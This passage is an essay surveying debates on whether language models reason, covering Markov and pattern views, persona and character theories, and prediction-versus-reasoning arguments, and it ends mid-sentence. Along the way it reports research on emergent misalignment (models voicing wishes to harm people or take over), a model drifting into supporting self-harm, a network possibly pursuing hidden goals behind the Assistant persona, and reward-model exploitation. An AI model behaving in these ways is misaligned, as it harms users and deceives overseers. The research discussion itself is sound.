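Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, as when someone notices a doubt and decides to check. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack it entirely. They regard a model's "I'm not sure" as just another likely phrase, and they stress that a model must always output something. Their claim is too strong. Xie, Liu and Yao found that even a small model's confidence helped distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, so the network computes something related to its own reliability. A model can also output "I don't know", which is as much a way of withholding judgment as staying silent. A defender could reply that the model may contain information about its reliability without using it to control what it writes.

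A human judgment expresses what the person values, and the person can lose money or a friendship if it is mistaken. The model loses nothing if the user moves to the new city and regrets it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the result is a condition they call Epistemia, in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation. The user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A search engine returns several documents for the reader to compare, but an assistant gives one finished answer. The researchers distinguish Epistemia from trusting a machine too much, because that mistake presupposes a source that could deserve trust, and they think a language model is not one. Epistemia can occur even when the answer is correct, as when someone reads six accurate paragraphs about the job offer and feels that the matter is settled.

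Epistemia has been presented as a consequence of how models are built, but it depends at least as much on how people use them. A person who does whatever a wise friend suggests has skipped the work of judging, even though the friend did that work. Another person might treat a model's answer as a list of points to check, and so still do the judging. Epistemia could therefore be common even if models reasoned well, so evidence of it would not show that they reason badly.

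### Does the Markov description exclude reasoning?

The random walk argument is one of several that draw on probability theory. In a Markov process, the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. For example, a simple weather model is a Markov process if it bases tomorrow's chance of rain only on today's weather. A language model also fits the definition if the "state" is all the text in its context window, which is the text it can take as input at once. A Markov kernel is the rule that assigns to each state the probabilities of what follows. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as an implicit kernel, meaning that its weights determine all these probabilities without listing them in a table.

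The paper uses this description to say what logical consistency would require. Changing the order of the facts in the job question leaves the reasons as they were, so it should also leave the probabilities as they were. Højer measures the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for its first token:

| Token | Salary mentioned first | Parents mentioned first | Difference |
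|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| No | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| It | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so the distance is 0.10, where a perfectly consistent reasoner would score 0. A reasoner should also assign a probability close to 1 to a conclusion that follows from the premises. Pretraining does not directly optimize for either property. It rewards matching existing text, and Højer concludes that any consistency a model has reflects regularities in that text. The paper recommends calling the process "inference", in the statistician's sense of drawing on a sample of data, instead of "reasoning".

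The measure is useful, though people would not score 0 on it either. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers preferred the stockings on the right of the table, although all the pairs were identical. The Markov description, however, can't support the conclusion. Any computer with finite memory, including one running a chess program or a theorem prover, is a Markov process in the same sense, because its memory and any input determine what it does next. The comparison with the weather also obscures a difference of scale. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, a full window can be in any of 10^500,000 states. The state here also includes the whole conversation, even though textbooks call Markov processes memoryless.

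Even a machine that weighs considerations ideally can be a Markov process. A machine that used the logistic formula for estimating the weights people give to considerations to evaluate every job offer would plainly be weighing considerations. It would also be a Markov process, because the formula assigns probabilities to outcomes for any given input and is therefore a Markov kernel.

If a language model is pictured as walking on a graph, the links between single tokens can't have fixed probabilities, because what follows "Yes" depends on whether the user asked about a job or about ketchup. Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow for this by letting every step depend on the whole preceding text. But then the walk moves between texts, and until the context window is full, each step reaches a longer text that the walk has never visited. Their claim that walks stay in frequently visited regions draws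 on results about simpler processes, so it needs a separate argument here.

Defenders have a better argument based on training. They argue that next-token prediction doesn't require logic, so nobody should assume that a model reasons when imitation would be enough. Højer grants that modern models are far more expressive than simple Markov models but stresses that training still optimises them for likely text. This is a reasonable point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish that training produced no reasoning, since working out the answer is sometimes the best way to predict the text.

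Completing a pattern can mean applying a rule to a new case. Shanahan gives the example of a prompt containing "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by "crick, crack ->". The likely continuation is "cruck". Shanahan calls this pattern completion, but denies that models only cut and paste fragments of their training text. "Recommend the option with the stronger reasons" is also a rule. If a model could apply it to an offer it had never seen, it would be weighing considerations. *Against LLM Reductionism* similarly objects that the phrase "just pattern matchers" suggests rote memorisation without giving any evidence of it.

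### Approximate retrieval

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposes that models which write out reasoning perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

On Kambhampati's account, the training data contains a huge number of worked problems. Given a new problem, the model writes intermediate text, which changes the context for every later token and makes pieces of suitable solutions more likely to appear. The model then combines these pieces. Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling to jog one's memory, which can help even if the words make no sense. This would explain why replacing a model's written reasoning with irrelevant text sometimes does no harm, as his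 laboratory reported in 2025. It would also explain the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks can identify successful attempts to train on.

The same article reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in May 2026. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement. Nobody had written that proof before, so the model can have retrieved only pieces of it, and something had to choose and arrange them into a valid argument. Mathematicians also build proofs largely from methods they have learned. The more of this work the word "approximate" is taken to cover, the harder it is to distinguish the hypothesis from the claim that models reason. The two still differ, because Kambhampati thinks that models mostly don't learn the general procedure for a type of problem. If so, they should fail once a problem needs more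 steps than their training prepared them for. He calls this limit the inference horizon, and newer models have extended it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who argued against Bender in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* debate, rejects this criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that well-known negative results from Apple researchers were wrong, that they came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also said that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would and that anyone can read its chain of thought. OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had prepared with the help of another model.

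Bubeck is right that failures in old models are poor evidence about new ones. His appeal to the chain of thought is weaker. Kambhampati also expects models to write text that looks like human reasoning, and a summary edited by people is even further from the model's actual process. Bubeck added that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain it away. That is sensible in mathematics, where others can check the proof. Nobody can check the answer to the job question that way, so it matters more whether the stated reasons produced it.

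### Mechanism, grounding and stakes

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes the parrot critique as refuted on some readings and valid on others, because nobody defined it clearly. Much of the confusion comes from treating two claims as one. The first, about mechanism, is that relevant reasons do not determine a model's answer according to their importance. The second, about the model's place in the world, is that it has no contact with the things it writes about and no stake in what happens to them.

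Whether a model has a stake in the outcome is a separate question from whether it can weigh options. A financial adviser loses nothing if a client takes the wrong job, and her advice doesn't express her own concerns, but she can still use the client's priorities to weigh the higher salary against the higher rent. Contact with the world is a matter of degree. By Shanahan's standard, an assistant that can look up current rents has more of it than the simple chatbot that couldn't inspect the pot. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that search tools can make answers more persuasive without adding understanding.

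Grounding matters more for weighing than for logic. The conclusion that Gilfred is splonky follows whatever "splonky" means, and once the weights are set, a weighted sum can also be calculated without knowing what they represent. But setting the weights requires judging, for example, how much it matters to live four hours from a sick mother. A model can take that weight only from what other people have written about such situations or from what the user tells it, so it will probably use a conventional weight that may not suit the user. That would be a flaw in the advice, but the model would still be weighing.

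### What to expect if the view is right

The Markov description fits any result, so only the claim about mechanism can be tested. If that claim is right, researchers who look inside a model should find associations between features of a question and typical answers, but no intermediate conclusions that the recommendation depends on. A probe might still detect that the user has dependants, since that fact affects which words are likely. Altering this information should then have less effect on the recommendation than on whether the answer mentions children.

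Kambhampati makes the clearest prediction about written reasoning. If the text works by helping the model recall something, its logic should often be unnecessary, and models should reach the same answers after reasoning that is irrelevant or wrong.

If this view is right, a model's choices should depend more on familiar wording than on the strength of the considerations. When a user asks whether to take a new job, raising the new salary from 5 to 50 per cent above the old one might affect the answer less than adding a stock phrase such as "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity". The model should do worst when an unusual fact overturns the standard advice, such as a passing mention that the new employer is about to go bankrupt.

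Finally, when a model explains its choice, the explanation should resemble those people usually give for such choices. It should also be no more accurate than an outsider's guess, the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

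## The view that models play a character who deliberates

On a second influential view, language models learn to infer what sort of person is writing, and what that person believes and wants. This helps them predict the next words, because how a message continues depends on who is writing it. After "If I were you, I would", a recruiter and a worried aunt would give different advice to someone deciding whether to leave a sick mother for a better-paid job in another city. On this view, a model's answer to that person is what a certain character would say, and if anyone weighs the salary against the mother's illness, it is the character.

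### Inferring the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. About a third came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed a different set, and a third from authors who believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles did not name their authors. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text, and a probe could then identify the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. Setting the starting activations to the average for the first type made the network write that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

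The network's articles contradicted one another, so it had no consistent beliefs of its own, but it had learned what each type of author would write. Andreas argues that real language models also sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who produced a text, though only partially and with mistakes, and that these inferred states then influence what the models write. In one network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated.

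The terms for this view come from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which calls the trained network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people but do not share people's goals. A good predictor can simulate characters with any goals, including foolish ones, because "being smarter does not make you unable to predict stupid systems".

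Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who settles on a part during the scene. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object need not have chosen one. It can give answers that fit the earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think that its character is unsettled in the same way, with many possible characters remaining until the conversation rules them out. (They note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording the object in a hidden monologue, which current models that reason before answering are able to do.)

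Both works deny that there is a player with its own aims behind the characters. Janus argues that a network that cared about prediction would try to make its text easier to predict, but that training gives it no reason to, since training never uses the network's own output. That is true of a base model, but the argument does not carry over to today's assistants, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and training rewards the successful ones.

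### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the view to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, which are characters based on the real people, fictional people and AI systems in its training text. They also claim that post-training refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it.

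Marks and colleagues illustrate the first claim with a story continued by a base model. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself. In the model's continuation, David is torn between helping a friend and protecting his ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that writing this requires the model to represent what Linda knows and what David wants. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to David and to the Assistant, which is the same kind of character.

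The view makes a prediction about training. If an example shows the Assistant giving a certain answer, training on it should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. One way to picture this is as Bayesian updating, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that a model has learned to write insecure code that nobody asked for, and that only three characters are possible:

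| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after | Probability after, if the user had asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The malicious character becomes about sixteen times as probable. In the last column, all three characters would comply with a request equally often, so the example leaves their probabilities unchanged.

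Real models behave in roughly this way. Training on insecure code can lead a model to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. Training on the same code does not have this broad effect if the prompts explicitly request insecure code. The change of character is also far from complete. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that, in three models with emergent misalignment, between 6 and 12.6 per cent of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before the training.

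This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the explanation came after the result. If training had only made the models sloppy, the same reasoning would have explained that too, since the careless character gains the most probability in the table. Another result is harder to explain after the fact. A model trained to use archaic bird names may then say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A defender of the pattern view could reply that old names and old facts appear in the same books.

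The evidence from behaviour has a similar problem. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, put in charge of a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues explain both examples by saying that the Assistant inherits traits from human characters. But most explanations of sugar cravings contain the phrase "our ancestors", so a model that only completed patterns would write it too. The blazer is better evidence because an imagined shopkeeper explains it better than any standard phrase does.

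Evidence from inside the models distinguishes the two views better. Researchers can decompose activations into patterns called features and check which texts activate each one. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who face one. In GPT-4o, researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active after training that causes emergent misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it increases the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduces that behaviour. So the bad training seems to have drawn on an existing representation of bad characters. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their view.

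### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the Assistant lies among other characters. They instructed three open models to play 275 roles, including editor, consultant, ghost and leviathan. The models answered 240 questions in each role under five versions of the instructions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that did not express the role, averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role, and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

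In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to professional roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction and nearer the middle of the next nine. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average over all the fully played roles.

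Steering along this axis changes who seems to be speaking. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally wrote that Alibaba had developed it. When its activations were pushed away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering also affects base models, which have not been trained to be assistants. When pushed towards the Assistant end, they more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often with a religious purpose. This supports the claim that the Assistant developed from helpful human characters in the training text.

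A model can drift away from the Assistant character during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, activations stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. In one conversation described by Anthropic, Llama 3.3 70B gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually supported thoughts of self-harm.

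Lu and colleagues prevented this with a method called activation capping, which enforces a minimum position on the axis:

new activations = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis, h·v is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum position. If v has length 1 and the minimum is 5, a position of 3 makes the bracket −2, so the formula adds 2 units of v. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign a harmful persona, with no loss on tests of general ability.

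These experiments show that something like a character exists in the activations and affects what the models write. But they measured identity and harmfulness, not how much a character cares about money or family.

### Whose weights?

If the view is right, the considerations and their weights belong to the character, so different characters will weigh the same facts differently. In the earlier weighted sum for the job offer, a career coach might give closeness to family a weight of 4, which makes the total +4, and recommend the move 98 per cent of the time. A family counsellor might give it a weight of 9, which makes the total −1, and recommend the move 27 per cent of the time.

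Now suppose that the conversation leaves a 70 per cent chance that the model is playing the coach and a 30 per cent chance that it is playing the counsellor. The model will recommend the move 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 77 per cent, of the time. A single adviser with a total of +1.2 would recommend it equally often. But the first sentences of an answer are a much better guide to the recommendation when there are two possible characters, because they largely settle which one is speaking. Weights estimated from all the answers together would describe neither the coach nor the counsellor.

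A user can also change the character without meaning to. Someone who adds "My mother is ill and I haven't slept for a week" gives the model a fact about her mother that should count in its deliberation. But Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures of this kind move models away from the Assistant, so the message might also change how much weight the model gives to everything else. For example, the model might weigh a salary differently because the user sounded upset when she mentioned it, which users probably wouldn't want.

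### Does simulated deliberation count?

Simulating a process sometimes means carrying it out. A simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, but a simulated calculator that turns 17 and 25 into 42 has added them. Weighing considerations is like addition. If salary and distance each affect a model's recommendation according to their importance, and their combined effect determines it, then weighing has taken place, whether we attribute it to the character or the network.

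But an author can write about someone deliberating without doing any weighing. A novelist can say that a woman lay awake for a week over a job offer, never consider the offer's merits, and choose her decision to suit the plot. David's lukewarm reference might follow from his ambition, or from the fact that betrayal makes a better story. An author who gives a character the right answers to new sums has to work them out, but a plausible recommendation about a job is much easier to invent. The character view is therefore compatible with both real weighing and a convincing portrayal of it, and only experiments on the model can show which occurs.

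Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then probed their activations to measure how far they represented beliefs from the period as true, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of such claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained the claims 14 per cent of the time. A more thorough method of training a character raised the scores by 0.12, and the model maintained the claims 62 per cent of the time. In the version with emergent misalignment, the scores of false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

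A model can voice a character's beliefs while its activations still represent them as false, much as an actor playing Darwin still knows about DNA. The same could be true of a character's priorities. The results suggest that deeper training makes a character less superficial. The Assistant has had far more training than these historical figures, but the experiment did not test it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a character can have a mind. Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive replies. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the character exists in the conversation and not in any one copy of the model. They suggest that it has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict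 what happens. By this standard, characters in Dungeons and Dragons don't have minds, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers likewise argues that what users talk to is tied to the thread of a conversation, but he credits it only with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires".

Keeling and Street's standard has a practical advantage for the narrower question of whether a character weighs considerations, since researchers can check whether a fixed set of weights on those considerations predicts the character's choices. Birch's objection matters less for this question because the character can make a recommendation within a single reply.

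### Influences outside the character

Even a character that weighs considerations well might not determine the model's answer. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that selects characters. A company that trained its model to keep users talking could end up with one that switches to whichever character holds the user's attention, even though no character has that aim. The coach and the counsellor might each give honest advice about the job, while the choice between them depended on which would prolong the chat.

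In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, the user's message says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets. Heads means a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the experiment, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect the text even when the user is the one speaking. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against the extreme view that a trained model is purely a predictor, though they think such observations do little to decide between the other possibilities. The network itself might have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits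 might affect everything the model writes.

A bias towards a particular answer may matter more for advice. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They suggest that the network failed to combine conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. That may be right, but an explanation that treats every uncharacteristic answer as a failed portrayal of the character is hard to refute. A similar bias in the job question could produce a "No" that doesn't reflect how anyone weighed the considerations, and the user would have no obvious error to notice.

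Marks and colleagues write that they are "genuinely uncertain" whether understanding the Assistant character is enough to explain an assistant's behaviour. They expect more post-training to create more room for goals outside any character. They had not found their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible that this will change. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* predicts a different change, in which training that involves acting and seeing the results should favour an accurate self-description over an arbitrary role. A simulated John F. Kennedy can't telephone his wife, while an assistant that describes itself as an AI finds that its users and software tools are real.

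### Predictions on the disputed points

Researchers should find representations of the speaker's traits inside the model that also respond to people in stories. Altering these representations should change how much each consideration counts, even when the facts of the job offer stay the same. The pattern view gives no particular reason to expect such an orderly shift.

This view makes a less definite prediction about written reasoning. If a model treats the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the answer should usually follow from it, because a sensible character who has just argued for staying will not recommend the move. Inserting a new argument into the reasoning should then change the recommendation. But the network might instead determine the answer first and generate reasoning to fit it, as novelists do when they write towards an ending they have already chosen. Marks and colleagues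 say it is unclear whether models treat reasoning as part of the Assistant's behaviour or as a separate calculation that helps to simulate that behaviour.

If this view is right, a model's choices should fit one stable set of weights on considerations such as pay while the character stays the same, and a different set when the character changes. For example, an instruction to answer as a career coach should make the model give pay more weight across many different job offers, including unfamiliar ones. The Assistant should also show some human biases, since it derives from human characters.

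If this view is right, a model should explain its choice as the character would. The explanation will be accurate where the character's stated priorities also drive the choice. It should be inaccurate where the choice depends on influences the character wouldn't know about, such as a bias towards "No", or where the network does something differently from a human. For example, a model that added two numbers by an unusual method should still describe carrying the one.

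## The view that models were trained to predict but learned to reason

Defenders of a third view accept that developers train language models to predict text, but argue that the models learned to reason because reasoning was often the best way to predict text. When someone asks whether to move away from a sick mother for a better-paid job, the network itself may, on this view, weigh the salary against the distance from her, whether or not it is also playing a character. Four arguments support this view, but some establish much less than its defenders want.

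### Objectives and mechanisms

In a 2026 essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who call models mere predictors confuse what shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

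Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the AI company, which wants profit, while next-token prediction corresponds to a learning process inside the brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next and adjusting its connections to predict better. A child learns to add partly because adding helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". On this account, people and models both learn through prediction, but the steps they use to work out a sum are not themselves predictions.

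Predictive coding may be wrong about brains, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Alexander also describes research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is purely a prediction task, and the model solves it by counting the characters so far. It represents that count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and it compares positions by rotating the curve. The goal of predicting the next token doesn't specify that method.

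Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, describe the opposite inference, that a model trained to predict text only predicts text, as the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just pigment in oil. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a more careful version, which they call the etiological strategy because it appeals to a model's origins or workings. They argue that an explanation in terms of prediction can replace one in terms of reasoning only if the two compete and the first is better. Often they don't compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, is both a prediction task and a logic task. The explanation in terms of prediction is also uninformative, because it fits whatever a model writes and so can't be used to forecast which problems the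 model will get wrong.

Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. Training text is full of such reports, so a model would produce them whether or not it was conscious. The same exception seems to cover much advice, including stock conclusions like "On balance, I would take the offer".

The distinction between objective and mechanism therefore refutes the argument that models cannot reason because they were trained to predict, but it is not evidence that they do reason. An objective can also have lasting effects on the mechanism it produces. For example, people still crave sugar, although the craving no longer helps most of them survive. Alexander accepts that the strengths and weaknesses of people and models depend on what each had to predict.

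### What it takes to predict 347 × 28

Suppose a text contains "347 × 28 =" and a language model has to predict 9,716. It could have memorised this product, because there are only 81,000 ways to multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which is millions of times the number of words in a typical training set. A model that reliably predicts products it has never seen must have some method of multiplying.

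Shortcuts can still give part of the answer to 347 × 28. Rounding 347 to 350 gives 9,800, so the answer probably starts with 9. The last digits multiply to 56, so it ends in 6. A model that used these two shortcuts and guessed the two middle digits would be right once in a hundred attempts, and its loss on the answer would be about 4.6. A model that could multiply would have a loss near 0, so training favours learning to multiply.

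Models don't always learn the method a task requires through ordinary training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines the internals of a transformer that learned to multiply long numbers after its developers trained it with written steps and gradually removed them. The paper concludes that ordinary next-token training does not push a transformer to connect the distant digits on which the answer depends.

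*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way the problem is laid out. In school multiplication, each step needs only two digits and a carry. A network with 321 parameters, built to work in such local steps, learned the rules and then multiplied numbers 683 times longer than its training examples without error. Standard transformers almost never succeed on numbers longer than those they trained on, and making them bigger doesn't help. These results concern networks that must give the answer directly, whereas an assistant can write down intermediate results, such as 6,940 and 2,776, and add them.

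A network can also start with a shortcut and later learn a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. It first memorised its training sums, getting all of them right and most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it could do unseen sums as well, and it then lost the memorised answers. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a less impressive case, a network that seems to choose legal moves in the board game Othello with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few principles.

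Critics often cite models' failures as evidence that they use shortcuts. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Earlier models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues call the use of such cases the robustness strategy. They think it fails when something other than a missing ability explains the mistake equally well. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may do so because it receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. People also make mistakes similar to the one about the surgeon. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

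That is a fair defence against isolated failures, but success on familiar problems still isn't evidence that a model is using a method. Altered problems are a better test, though Grzankowski and colleagues point out that someone has to decide how different a problem must be to count as new.

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, explains why predicting text might teach reasoning when predicting other things has not. Language leaves out most details and keeps the facts that people care about. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A model predicting video has to predict details such as shadows, which text mostly omits in favor of what happened and why. Rothschild argues that only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across many subjects. To work out what happens to a roll of toilet paper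 on a table with one short leg, for example, a model has to combine facts about shapes, slopes and gravity.

Training on prediction rewards weighing reasons much less than it rewards multiplication. Suppose half the people asking about a job describe an offer that 70 per cent of advisers would recommend, and the other half describe one that only 30 per cent would. A model that weighed the facts well enough to tell the offers apart would have an average loss of 0.61 on the advisers' verdicts. One that ignored the facts and always gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. Weighing the facts reduces the loss because advisers respond to reasons, but only by 0.08, compared with 4.6 for the multiplication.

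### No true next token

Reinforcement learning scores text that the model wrote itself, so there is no true next token to predict. Defenders of the third view conclude that the trained model is a policy rather than a predictor. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation, the tokens in the vocabulary as the actions, and the model as the policy. On this view, the model's 0.66 for "Yes" is a tendency to choose that word, like a chess player's habit of opening with the king's pawn, rather than a forecast.

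*Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Without it, the ideal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were in human text. This is a good reply to Murray Shanahan's claim that a trained model still represents a slightly skewed distribution over human writing.

But reward may leave more of the old predictor in place than the argument suggests. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) analyses an ideal update that raises reward while staying close to the current model. Such an update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Suppose that raters equally like careful answers in favour of moving and careful answers in favour of staying, and that the earlier model favoured moving three times as often.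 The updated model will keep that three-to-one ratio, which the merits of the offer played no part in setting.

In some cases, reinforcement learning amounts to next-token prediction in which the true next token comes from text the model wrote. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves this for the first round of a simple procedure in which a model learns from its own successful answers. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers include working and are always right, while the rest are guesses that are right half the time. About 18 per cent of the correct answers then include working. A model that learns to predict those correct answers will show its working about 18 per cent of the time, and another round raises the figure to about 31 per cent.

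The distinction between objective and mechanism also limits the policy argument. Training a model to earn reward doesn't make it compare expected rewards as it writes, just as training it to predict doesn't make it think about tokens. "The model selects text by expected reward" describes what training favoured, but how the model arrives at that text remains an open question.

What earns the reward also matters. A program can check a product or a proof, so reward in mathematics mostly goes to correct answers. For advice, the score usually comes from a reward model, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that naive training can exploit its errors. A rater who spends two minutes reading advice about a job can tell whether it mentions the sick mother and sounds sensible, but not whether the mother's illness affected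 the recommendation, and she never learns how the move turned out. Such a reward favours text that persuades people it is well judged. Good judgment helps a model write such text, especially when raters notice ignored facts, but a model can also write it without good judgment.

### Belief without a brain

To weigh a higher salary against a higher rent, a model needs something like the belief that both are higher. Dispositional theories define belief by what a system tends to do, so under these theories a machine made of numbers can have beliefs if it has the right tendencies. Anyone who thinks such a machine can't believe anything will also deny that it weighs the salary against the rent.

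In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever sort of brain produces the pattern and however it came about. For machines, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*", which leaves out conscious experience. Suppose a user has said that their new job pays 20 per cent more. The assistant has this belief* if it gives the figure when asked, uses it when drawing up a budget, and rarely denies it or claims not to know. It should also draw obvious consequences, such as a larger tax bill, and continue to do all this unless it gets evidence against the figure.

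Models from early 2025 often failed this test. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named iron as the element two places to the right of manganese, then a few lines later named cobalt, the correct answer. Schwitzgebel found the models much more consistent on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. In Schwitzgebel's own theory, full belief includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, so a system with no conscious experiences would be at most a borderline believer.

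In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested newer models for this kind of stability. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about how likely something was and some about what to do. They then tried to predict some of the answers from the others, using a single number to represent the model's degree of belief.

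Some of the questions put the same decision in different words. In one version, the model should act if the probability is above a third. In another, missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, acting is a bet that wins r points or loses one, which is worth taking when

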